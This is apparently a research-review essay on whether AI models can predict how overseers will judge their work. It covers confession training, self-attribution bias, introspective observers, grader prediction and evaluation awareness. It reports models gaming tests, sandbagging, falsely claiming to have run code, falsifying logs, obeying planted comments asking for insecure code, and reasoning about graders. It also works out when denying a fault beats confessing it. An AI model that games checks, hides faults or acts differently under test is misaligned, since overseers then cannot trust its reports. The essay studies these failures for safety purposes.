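The same questions apply to the agent that stored a benchmark's answers. Suppose the developer reads "12 times faster" and prepares to release the program. Does the developer know about the stored answers? Will they release the program or send it back? If they release it, was that reasonable?

If a model performed in this case as GPT-5 did on SimpleToM, it would almost always infer that the developer doesn't know about the problem. But about a third of the time, it would predict that the developer will send the program back, even though nothing has alerted them to a problem. More often than not, it would also judge the developer unreasonable for releasing the program.

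These mistakes affect the two verdicts differently. A developer who knew about the stored answers would send the program back, so a model that wrongly expects this has effectively given the informed verdict when asked for the immediate one. That would be a serious handicap for a deceiver, but it matters less for an agent trying to work out what an informed developer would object to.

An honest agent could still mislead people if it writes its report as if the developer already knew about the stored answers, because it would then have no reason to mention them. If the developer raises no objection, the agent may take that as consent. Asking the agent whether the developer knows about the stored answers before it reports might be enough to fix this, since models answer that kind of question correctly, but nobody asks it in ordinary work.

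The judgment question also differs from the verdict an agent most needs to predict, which is the developer's verdict on the agent. The question is about the developer, who didn't know about the stored answers, while the agent knew about them. To get both right, a model has to judge each by what they knew at the time, and the SimpleToM judgment scores suggest that this is difficult for models.

### Stronger models

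Some stronger models do much better at predicting behaviour from mental states, though the evidence is limited. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. In one task, the model read part of a conversation and chose which of four descriptions fitted a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the other, it saw only a description of the speaker's mental states and chose which of four continuations came next.

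GPT-5 scored 93–95% on the first task and 15–17% on the second, where guessing would score 25%. Most of the other models showed a similar drop. Gemini 3 Pro's drop was smaller, from 98–99% on the first task to 80–87% on the second. On a sample of 20 questions from the second task, a professional counsellor answered all 20 correctly, while another expert and Gemini 3 Pro each answered 16 correctly.

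The second task is artificial, because an agent usually knows what it and its overseer have been talking about. It also seems to measure something besides theory of mind. Most models scored below chance, so something must have drawn them towards the wrong continuations, which GPT-4o wrote. Perhaps these looked more natural to other models than the real one did. When the researchers replaced the GPT-4o continuations with ones from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 95%, depending on the type of conversation. But Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on the hard version, so the gap can't be inherent to language models.

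Yadav and colleagues also copied Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning into the prompts of weaker models, after masking any mention of the answer's letter. Mistral 24B's score on the counselling conversations rose from 6% to 60% with Gemini's reasoning, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. The copied text still included Gemini's reasons for rejecting the other options, so Mistral may just have followed it to the answer. The result shows that Gemini's reasoning led to the right answers, but it doesn't show that Mistral had an unused ability of its own.

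Another experiment tested models for the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how much others share their knowledge. In the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers for an object that somebody had moved. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where the character would believe the object was, at every level of reasoning effort. GPT-4o's answers were erratic. GPT-5 showed no sign of the bias on this classic false-belief task, but its mistakes on SimpleToM closely resemble it. Perhaps the model uses the story's familiar form to choose which kind of reasoning to apply.

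Gemini 3 Pro's results are the strongest evidence in these studies that models can close the gap, but Google replaced that model in March 2026. The best models of late 2026 may do considerably better, though tests of small or fast models can't establish that.

### Everyday norms

Even if a system correctly predicts what its overseer will believe, it still has to predict whether they will object. Models are very good at predicting what people in general think of everyday behaviour.

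*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, mumbling and eating, with 15 settings, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. By coincidence, there were also 555 participants, all from the United States. Each rated 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

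The models had to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give, to two decimal places. The researchers asked five times per scenario and averaged the replies. They then calculated how far each model's estimates fell from the true averages, and did the same for each participant's ratings:

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants with a larger error | The same, with the model's estimates rounded to whole numbers |
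|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had a larger average error than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but its estimates tracked the human averages slightly more closely (they explained 91% of the variation, against 89%). It was better at ranking the scenarios but worse at *calibration*, which here means giving scores close to the actual ones. An approval-directed agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted rating mainly needs the ranking to be right, while an agent that acts only if it expects a rating above 7, and otherwise asks first, also needs good calibration.

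The comparison with participants favors the models, because participants gave their own opinions and weren't trying to predict the average. Suppose people's ratings of a scenario follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A typical person's own rating will then be about 1.6 points from the average, even if that person knows exactly what everyone else thinks. A model with an error of 0.8 points would easily do better. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are partly reporting a standard they believe others share, which is plausible. They also suggest asking people to predict the average. Without that test, the study shows that models predict average opinion accurately, but not that they do it better than people could.

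Participants rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and the estimates from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low. The participants probably pictured someone reading a hymn or a prayer, while the models' estimates may reflect reading a novel. All four models rated mumbling at the movies two to three points too low, although mumbling is about the most considerate way to speak there. They also all overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, perhaps because fiction rarely describes the people sitting nearby.

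"Reading in church" can describe more than one act, as can the coding agent's "caches results for repeated inputs". A model can apply the right standards and still predict the wrong verdict if it misidentifies the act.

Different companies' models also tend to be wrong in the same direction. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. So a developer who uses one company's model to check another's predictions will catch fewer mistakes than if the errors were independent.

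These results support Christiano's claim that a rough model of people's preferences is easy to obtain, at least for conduct that people often write about. Novels and advice columns often discuss how to behave on buses and at funerals, but there is much less text about whether a developer minds if a coding agent edits a configuration file without asking. A model that accurately judges manners in church may not be as accurate on that kind of question.

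### One overseer or the average

An agent usually answers to a particular person or team. Suppose an agent tidying a project could delete some old test files, which would please 60 out of 100 developers and anger the other 40. The prediction "60% would approve" is exactly right about developers in general, but an agent that deletes the files on that basis will still anger 40 of the 100.

A short calculation shows how little a better estimate of the average can help. Let m be the average rating that a group of overseers would give an action, σ the standard deviation of their ratings, and p the system's prediction. If the system makes the same prediction for everyone, its average squared error is

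(p − m)² + σ²

If a system's error in predicting the overseers' average is 0.8 points and the spread among overseers is 2 points, the squares add up to 0.64 + 4 = 4.64, so its typical error for one overseer is about 2.15 points. Perfect knowledge of the average would only reduce that to 2. To do better, the system has to predict how the individual overseer differs from the others.

Models are poor at predicting how a particular person's answers will differ from the average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examines predictions of how 1,728 people answered 133 questions from 18 studies. The models predicted fairly well which questions would get high answers on average, with a correlation of 0.774 between the average prediction and the average human answer. The researchers then subtracted each question's average from both the human answers and the predictions, to test whether the models could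 predict who would answer above or below the average. The adjusted predictions matched individuals poorly. Giving the models richer personas, which are descriptions of the person to imitate, didn't solve the problem.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports similar trouble with newer models. On three tasks that involved predicting individuals' responses, the best accuracies were 32.4%, 43.1% and 49.0%. The models' predictions also varied less than people's actual answers. Across nine tasks, the standard deviation of the predictions was 0.53 times that of the human answers for Claude Opus 5, 0.70 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.93 times for Centaur-70B. Of the three, Claude Opus 5 predicted the average answers most accurately and Centaur-70B least accurately.

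After a few months, a coding agent that keeps a record could draw on hundreds of a developer's instructions, corrections and complaints. That record should be far more useful for predicting the developer's judgments than a persona that gives their age and politics, although these studies don't test this.

Nearly every developer would object to a report that hides stored answers, so predicting the average developer's view is good enough in that case. The same is true of Christiano's examples, such as people not wanting to hear lies. Developers differ much more about deleting old files or trading readable code for speed, and an agent that doesn't know its developer's views can ask.

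### Where models' moral judgments differ from people's

Moral judgments are a harder test than manners because they depend on who did what to whom and why. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) compares models with people on moral dilemmas in which the story's author may be at fault. All the models except Qwen3-235B-A22B blamed the author more than people did. Similarly, in SimpleToM, most models faulted Mary for buying chips she had no reason to suspect.

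But the models in that study were giving their own verdicts. A model could judge the author harshly and still predict correctly that most people would be lenient. The bias would affect an agent only if it assumed the overseer would share its verdict. Such an agent would expect too many objections, so it would ask permission too often and turn down some acceptable work. This is annoying but usually safer than expecting too few objections.

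Models can also agree with people on a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares five models with people on stories about whistleblowing. The models' moral judgments resembled people's, but the motives they attributed to the characters did not. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group made little difference. The study covers only one type of story and only in English, so its findings may not apply to other moral questions or languages.

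An agent that is wrong about motives could still predict verdicts correctly until the verdict depends on the motive. For example, a developer might forgive an agent that stored a benchmark's answers because it thought the program would only run on those inputs, but stop using one that stored them to get a better score. The code and the report could be identical in both cases, so an agent that predicted the verdict from those alone would get one of them wrong.

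## How well models judge their own past actions

An agent that has stored a benchmark's answers has more information about its work than an outside judge would, because it has processed the code, the inputs and its own reasons for taking the shortcut. But it writes the description that any judgment depends on, and it may favour itself.

Suppose the developer asks whether the code follows the instructions, and the agent wrongly says it does. The agent may have missed the fault, perhaps because it classed the stored answers as ordinary caching, or it may have seen the fault and not reported it. The developer can't tell which from the answer alone. A more specific question could help if the agent missed the fault, but an agent that hid it needs a reason to be honest.

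### Identical actions, different ratings

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept an action fixed and changed where it appeared in a chat between a user and the assistant, the role the model plays. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new chat, as a proposal from an unspecified source. In another condition, it appeared in the assistant's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. They also had models write something and rate it within a single response.

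In one task, models tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues, and rated how correct each fix was. The benchmark's tests showed which fixes worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing would score 0.5. When models rated their own fixes in a new chat, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the fix was in the assistant's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the fix in one response. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for fixes that failed.

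The models caught the same faults in the new chat, so ignorance of the faults can't explain this drop. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 in every position when a different model had written the code, so the wording of the request can't explain it either. Telling a model that it had written something made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the model's own work was already on its side of the conversation. Perhaps models tend to stay consistent with what they have just done, but Khullar and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

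Models could be much more lenient toward a harmful action when it appeared as their own. In one test, researchers planted comments in a program's files, disguised as notes from its maintainers, that asked for insecure code. They kept only the cases where the model had obeyed, then asked whether the resulting code should be approved. In one setting, approval was five times as likely when the code appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated company mailbox, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new chat, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more had no consistent effect.

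These tasks were short and simple, and an AUROC of 0.99 suggests that many of the failing fixes were easy to spot. The bias could be larger or smaller in a long working session with subtler faults.

*Self-preference*, a model's tendency to pick its own output over alternatives, is harder to interpret. Khullar and colleagues review earlier studies which found that GPT-4 can recognise its own writing. These studies linked this recognition to a preference for that writing, and traced self-preference to models giving higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. But a strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Comparing ratings of the same action avoids this problem because the action's quality stays constant.

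A developer will therefore probably get a more lenient judgment of code by asking the agent that wrote it at the end of the session than by pasting it into a new chat. Using a new chat is an easy fix if the fault is visible in the code, but the new chat may lack the evidence if the fault depends on something the agent did or noticed during the session.

### How confessions work

OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, tried to improve the agent's own account instead. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a *confession*, a second output that reports how well its answer complied with its instructions. The procedure works like this:

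1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one in letter and in spirit, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgment calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score trains only the confession and never changes the reward for the answer.

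*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, from ML Safety Newsletter, describes how OpenAI's researchers trained a model to admit to cheating. If the model cheats and then confesses, it gets a reward for the confession and keeps any reward it earned by cheating. The researchers reportedly used this process 25% of the time and trained on ordinary tasks the rest of the time.

A confession is close to a prediction of how an informed overseer would judge the model's work, because it states the standards for the answer and how the answer fell short of them. But the model writes the confession after answering, so a good one shows that the model can recognise a fault and doesn't show that it would have avoided it.

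### What GPT-5 confessed to

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and found that, on average, 4.4% of all responses broke an instruction without the model confessing to it. Particle.news' *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior* gives the average probability of a confession as 74.3%, which leaves about a quarter of the misbehaviour unconfessed. Both figures can be right. For example, if 17 of every 100 responses broke an instruction and the model confessed to 74.3% of those, about 4.4 of the 100 would contain unconfessed misbehaviour, though averages over different tests don't combine exactly like this.

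How often the model confessed to misbehaviour varied between tests. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes 12 evaluations, including one with the impossible task of writing a script that runs in essentially zero seconds. In 11 of the 12, the model confessed at least half the time. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports a rate of nearly 90% in some of the hacking tests.

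Five evaluations tested for hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were fact. Their combined results show how often the model confessed without cause:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but also in about 21% of cases where it had not hallucinated. (The four shares add up to 95.3%, so these rates are approximate.) Both rates matter, because a model that confessed after every answer would never miss a hallucination, but its confessions would be useless. A developer who investigated every confession in these tests would find nothing wrong about one time in five.

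### Is honesty the easiest way to earn the reward?

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that can fool the grader of its answers usually won't learn to fool the grader of its confessions, because honesty is the "path of least resistance". They imagine a hard programming task where a real attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so a model that maximises reward will hack. In its confession, the model only has to show how it cheated rather than solve the problem, and the grader can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault.

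Let h be the probability that the grader accepts an honest confession, and d the probability that it accepts a false denial. Confessing earns more on average when

h > d

Even if the grader accepts half of false denials, honesty is the better strategy as long as the grader accepts more than half of honest confessions. The agent with the stored answers could quote the lines of code that return them, so the grader should accept its honest confessions almost every time.

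OpenAI tested this by using a weak grader for both outputs. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting. In its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, the model wrote that its counts might not be exact, but it labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" anyway. In its confession, it wrote that it had tried to alternate the counts but failed, and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

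During training, the grader caught fewer of the answers that broke the word limits, while the model's confessions became more accurate, eventually reporting nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence that a grader can miss failures in answers and still train honest confessions.

But the task suited the argument unusually well, because the model had reason to doubt its labels and even a grader that is bad at counting can check one sentence once somebody points to it. A run with the same weak grader but no reward for confessions would show how much of the improvement came from the confession training.

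The inequality also shows where the argument should fail. Suppose an agent has exploited a subtle, complicated flaw. The grader would overlook it 99% of the time and would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time. Then h is 0.95 and d is 0.99, so denial earns more. A model that can't tell which flaws the grader will overlook has to act on an average value of d, which favours confessing. In this scheme, predicting the grader more accurately weakens a model's incentive to be honest, because the model can confess to the faults the grader would catch and deny the rest.

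Models are also weak at reporting their motives, since a grader can check what a model did more easily than why. One of the evaluations tested for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Its prompt warned that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. Results appeared to get worse after confession training. When Barak and colleagues read the apparent misses, they found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay under the threshold. An overseer would probably care more about the omitted reason than about the wrong answers.

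Confessions also had mixed results as an aid to other monitors. Barak and colleagues gave them to a monitor meant to detect what influenced a model's answer, such as a hint in the prompt. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought. The researchers point out that confessions report broken instructions, so they were poorly suited to tests about influences rather than wrongdoing.

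### Confusion or concealment

OpenAI examined the cases where the model broke an instruction and failed to confess. In almost all of them, the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't recognised its mistake. The ML Safety Newsletter attributes every observed failure to confusion.

Confusion can produce these failures even when a model reports as accurately as it can. If a model correctly estimates a 30% chance that it broke an instruction, "complied" is its best single answer, but that answer will be wrong 30% of the time. The model can report this doubt in the confession's section on uncertainties, but that section doesn't help when the model is wrong without being uncertain.

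A further analysis by Barak and colleagues fits this account. They compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training, using another model to sort the confessions by how they dealt with misbehaviour. When the confessing model had behaved well, training changed little. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had occurred. This improvement is useful, but the model may simply be checking its work more thoroughly, and it isn't clear that it had been hiding anything before.

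The tests also gave the model little reason to hide anything. They were designed to provoke bad answers, and nothing in the training penalized the model for admitting to them afterwards. The finding about confusion is believable for GPT-5 in these tests, but it may not hold when a model expects an admission to have bad consequences, such as its developer discarding its work or retraining it.

### Awareness while cheating

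Reasoning written during a task can help separate the two explanations. If an agent calls a shortcut cheating in its chain of thought and later reports that it followed the rules, it did not simply miss the fault.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built text games, such as Wordle, that gave models access to a small file system with planted opportunities to cheat. A program can record every time a model uses one. In some games a file held the solution, and in others the source code revealed a bug that the player could exploit. Two-player games had a file containing the opponent's instructions and another that let the player insert text into what the opponent would read.

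Across 12 models, the models used at least one planted hack in an average of 17.2% of three-game runs. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited bugs in 34.8% of the relevant runs and tried to influence the opponent in only 3.8%.

Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think models knew what they were doing. They present chains of thought in which models acknowledge the rules, dismiss legitimate ways to play and then use the shortcut. They also found that a model that hacked once almost always hacked again in later games of the same run.

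The chains of thought are better evidence than the repetition because they show that models sometimes recognise cheating before they do it, although selected examples can't show how often. Repetition shows only that a model used the shortcut on purpose. A model that believed it was allowed to read the solution file would also read it again in the next game, and the standard instructions told models to follow the game's rules but didn't mention other files. Roth and colleagues accept that they can't always determine intent, since a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

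In another of their experiments, all five models tested hacked less often when the prompt explicitly forbade hacking and unintended behaviour. This is less direct evidence of awareness. To obey such a general instruction, a model has to recognise that the shortcut is forbidden, unless it just becomes more cautious about opening files at all. Hacking never fell to zero, so a model can apparently recognise a shortcut as forbidden and take it anyway, which METR also found when it questioned OpenAI's o3.

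A chain of thought that never mentions cheating is much harder to interpret, because the model may not have recognised the problem, or may have recognised it without writing that down.

### Questioning a model through a separate role

If a model has information about its conduct that isn't in its text, training might still teach it to answer questions about that conduct accurately. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes this approach by adding an *observer*, a third role in the chat beside the user and the assistant. The observer runs on the same model as the assistant and has access to the same internal computation, but its training rewards only accurate answers about what the assistant did or will do.

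The researchers started with Qwen3.6-27B. In some training examples, the observer saw a user's message and had to predict a fact about the assistant's reply, which the researchers checked against five sampled replies. In others, a hidden instruction gave the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the reply. Further training was meant to keep the assistant close to the original model, so that the observer's descriptions would still apply to it.

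They then tested whether the observer could detect kinds of misbehaviour that it had not trained on. These included changing an ethical judgment to please the user, lying under pressure, gaming a coding task's tests, and claiming to have run code without doing so. One test asked whether irrelevant information about people's values had shifted the assistant's numerical estimates. The assistant had answered without a chain of thought, so no method could read its reasoning. The average AUROC was:

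| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training given to the assistant, which answers about itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training for the assistant | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| A decoder that translates the assistant's internal activations into text | 0.796 |
| Follow-up questions to the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger outside model with the observer's training data | 0.684 |
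| Nemotron 3 Super, a larger outside model with the observer's training data | 0.647 |

In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer correctly answered that no code had run. The model therefore contained enough information to give the right answer. The assistant's error looks more like a failure to report the truth than a failure to recognize it, although training may also have taught the observer to work out facts that the assistant had never put together.

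The two outside models at the bottom of the table received the same training data, so their low scores suggest that access to the assistant's internal computation helps. The benefit is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because another outside model scored 0.828 by reading the transcript without any of this training, only 0.079 below the observer. The observer gained most on the tests of flattery and shifted estimates, where the text contains few clues. It was slightly worse than the best alternative at detecting lies under pressure.

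These results seem to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models rate their work more accurately when it appears to come from another source. But whether a bug fix works can be judged from the code, so the model that wrote it has little private information, and its bias makes its rating less accurate. Whether an assistant changed its opinion to please somebody is harder to judge from the text, so private information helps more. The observer has that information and describes the assistant in the third person, which may be why it did better than an assistant trained to describe itself. Barak and colleagues leave open the related question of whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's.

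Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming. On transcripts from the newly trained model, asking the assistant follow-up questions detected misbehaviour with an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776. This was close to the observer's 0.899. The researchers don't know why the assistant improved, but it may have picked up the observer's skill at describing its behaviour, or its misbehaviour may have become easier to detect.

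The evidence comes from one mid-sized model and yes-or-no questions, and the coding test had only 40 cases. None of the tests used a model deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective. The observer answers questions about the assistant's conduct, such as whether it ran the code, and predicting whether a developer would mind is a separate task. In the benchmark case, an observer might establish that the agent wrote the stored answers to raise its score. The code alone may not show this motive, which could decide how the developer judges the agent.

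The researchers advise against penalising the assistant whenever the observer reports misbehaviour, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer instead of behaving better. OpenAI similarly keeps the rewards for answers and confessions separate, because a model that loses reward for what it confesses has an incentive to confess less.

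## Predicting the verdict of a particular grader

A model that can describe its conduct accurately may still be unable to predict what score that conduct will get. Researchers have tested this ability directly by having models predict the scores that a judge, usually another model, gives their answers.

### Scores for finished answers

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had learned to predict text but had no training in predicting a judge. The model answered an open-ended request and then predicted five scores, each a whole number from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored the answer on the same qualities without seeing the predictions. The researchers measured the match as

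calibration = (1 − MAE/9)²

where MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. Perfect predictions earn 1. An average error of one point earns 0.79, and an average error of three points earns 0.44.

On three benchmarks of open-ended requests, the untrained model scored 0.702, 0.517 and 0.504, so its predictions were off by roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues call these scores well above chance and conclude that the ability is largely present before any training for it. That seems too strong for the two lower results. If a judge's scores were spread evenly from 2 to 8, a model that predicted random digits would get about 0.47, and one that always predicted 5 would get about 0.66.

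The researchers then trained the model with a method they call Self-Evaluation Elicitation, which alternates two phases. The first is reinforcement learning, with 70% of the reward for the quality of the answer and 30% for calibration. In the second, the researchers take answers that the model has just written, replace its predicted scores with the judge's actual ones, and train the model on those five numbers alone. They ran 15 rounds on 160 prompts and repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Base. The quality column shows how highly the judge rated the untrained model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

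| Model and benchmark | Quality before training | Calibration before | Calibration after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AlpacaEval | 0.788 | 0.702 | 0.746 |
| Qwen, Arena-Hard | 0.568 | 0.517 | 0.609 |
| Qwen, WildBench | 0.560 | 0.504 | 0.609 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval | 0.581 | 0.580 | 0.682 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 0.327 | 0.380 | 0.511 |
| Llama, WildBench | 0.328 | 0.369 | 0.531 |

Before training, both models were best calibrated on the benchmark where the judge rated their answers highest. This would happen if they predicted high scores for nearly everything. Two of the published examples fit this explanation. The untrained Qwen model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle, one with its magazine behind the trigger. It predicted a score of 8 for correctness, and the judge gave it 1. It also gave poor advice about a flashcard program that kept crashing, and predicted the same five scores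 as for the rifle (8, 8, 8, 2 and 2).

The trained model is better evidence that a small model can predict a judge. Its advice about the flashcard program was still mediocre, but it predicted 5 for both helpfulness and correctness, and the judge gave it 5 and 4. Its predictions also stayed accurate across the whole range of the judge's scores, whereas the untrained model did worse at the extremes. The training used only 160 prompts, but the model saw them repeatedly and wrote eight answers each time, so the judge may have scored about 19,200 answers in total.

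The predictions also transferred to judges that weren't used in training. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored the Qwen models' answers, the trained model was better calibrated than the untrained one on every benchmark, by 0.09 to 0.13 with Claude and 0.04 to 0.10 with Gemini. So the model learned something the three judges have in common. That could be a sound notion of quality, but it could also include mistakes they share, since models from different companies tended to err in the same direction when they predicted social norms. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the predictions match people's scores.

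### Grades for answers not yet written

An approval-directed agent has to predict its overseer's rating before it acts. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this, aiming to let small models pass on questions they would answer badly. Eleven models, with 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters, read a question and predicted in one word whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions covered medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, scientific programming and undergraduate exams. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which had the datasets' reference answers and graded all the models' answers to a question side by side.

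The smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did better, especially reasoning models, but accuracy varied widely between datasets.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was a report card in the prompt, which told the model the grade it had most often received on each kind of question. The other, for the four smallest models, was fine-tuning (further training) on grades that the judge had given them. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the five datasets, in percentage points:

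| Model | With report card | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −10 | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +55 | +52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +7 | +24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | +7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distilled Qwen 14B | +2 | not tested |
| GPT OSS 20B | −1 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | +15 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +37 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 Distilled Llama 70B | +15 | not tested |
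| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | +11 | not tested |
| GPT OSS 120B | +8 | not tested |

Llama 3.2 1B gained the most, including 91 points on competition mathematics and 90 on scientific programming. Its usual grade on both was "bad", so it could be right nearly every time by copying the report card. The mathematics test with report cards also had only about eight questions. These gains show that a model can use a record of past verdicts, but not that it can tell which of its answers will fail.

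Llama 3.3 70B is a stranger case because the judge was the same model. With the report card, its accuracy at predicting its grades rose by 59 points on the medical questions and 67 on the factual ones. Without the card, its accuracy was therefore at most 41% and 33%, while guessing among three grades would score about 33%. So a model can predict a grader badly even when the grader is a copy of itself. Llama's usual grade on both datasets was "great", so it had probably underrated its answers without the card.

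Here the models mostly had to predict their own competence. If a model can predict that it will get a medical question wrong, it can predict "bad" with little information about the judge's standards. Ashley and colleagues partly addressed this by reversing the rubric, so that the judge gave "great" to inaccurate and irrelevant answers. With report cards, most models still beat random guessing on most datasets, though they were less accurate than with the ordinary rubric. A record can therefore help a model predict a grader's verdicts even when the grader's standards are perverse.

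If a coding agent had never tried anything similar to the action it is considering, the stored answers in its record of its developer's reactions would be of little use. They would show only that the developer usually likes its speedups.

### Thinking about the grader unprompted

The models in both experiments predicted a grader's verdict because the prompt told them to, but some models do this without being told. In a study for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this *metagaming*, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. A model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. For example, a model with an impossible programming task reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work.

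They studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3. This part trained the model's capabilities and came before any safety or alignment training. They ran saved versions of the model through alignment tests, many of them built with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. On engineering tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming, a broader category, increased on both kinds of test.

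Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming rose steadily on one test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when asked directly. This suggests the training changed how often the model thought about being graded more than it changed how well the model could recognise a test.

Later alignment training had mixed effects. On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% of responses to 58.3%. In a test where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could count metagaming only when the model wrote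 it down, so they are still trying to determine whether the model stopped thinking about graders in this last test or just stopped mentioning them.

In real use, metagaming seems to be rare. OpenAI flagged possible cases in recent traffic and checked them by hand. It confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of public traffic. These are probably underestimates, because they leave out any metagaming that the flagging missed or that the model didn't write down.

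Newer models often recognise tests. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41–51% of samples in September 2026. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way. In October, Apollo also found a significant rise in voiced awareness in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon.

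### Wrong guesses about the grader

Recognising a test is easier than predicting what it rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can identify an alignment test and still conclude that it rewards following every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one. In a test where the model had to give a safety board a copy of its earlier survey answers, it considered more and more theories about what would earn reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change. If the model had been aiming for a high score and had worked out what the designers were looking for, that rate should have fallen.

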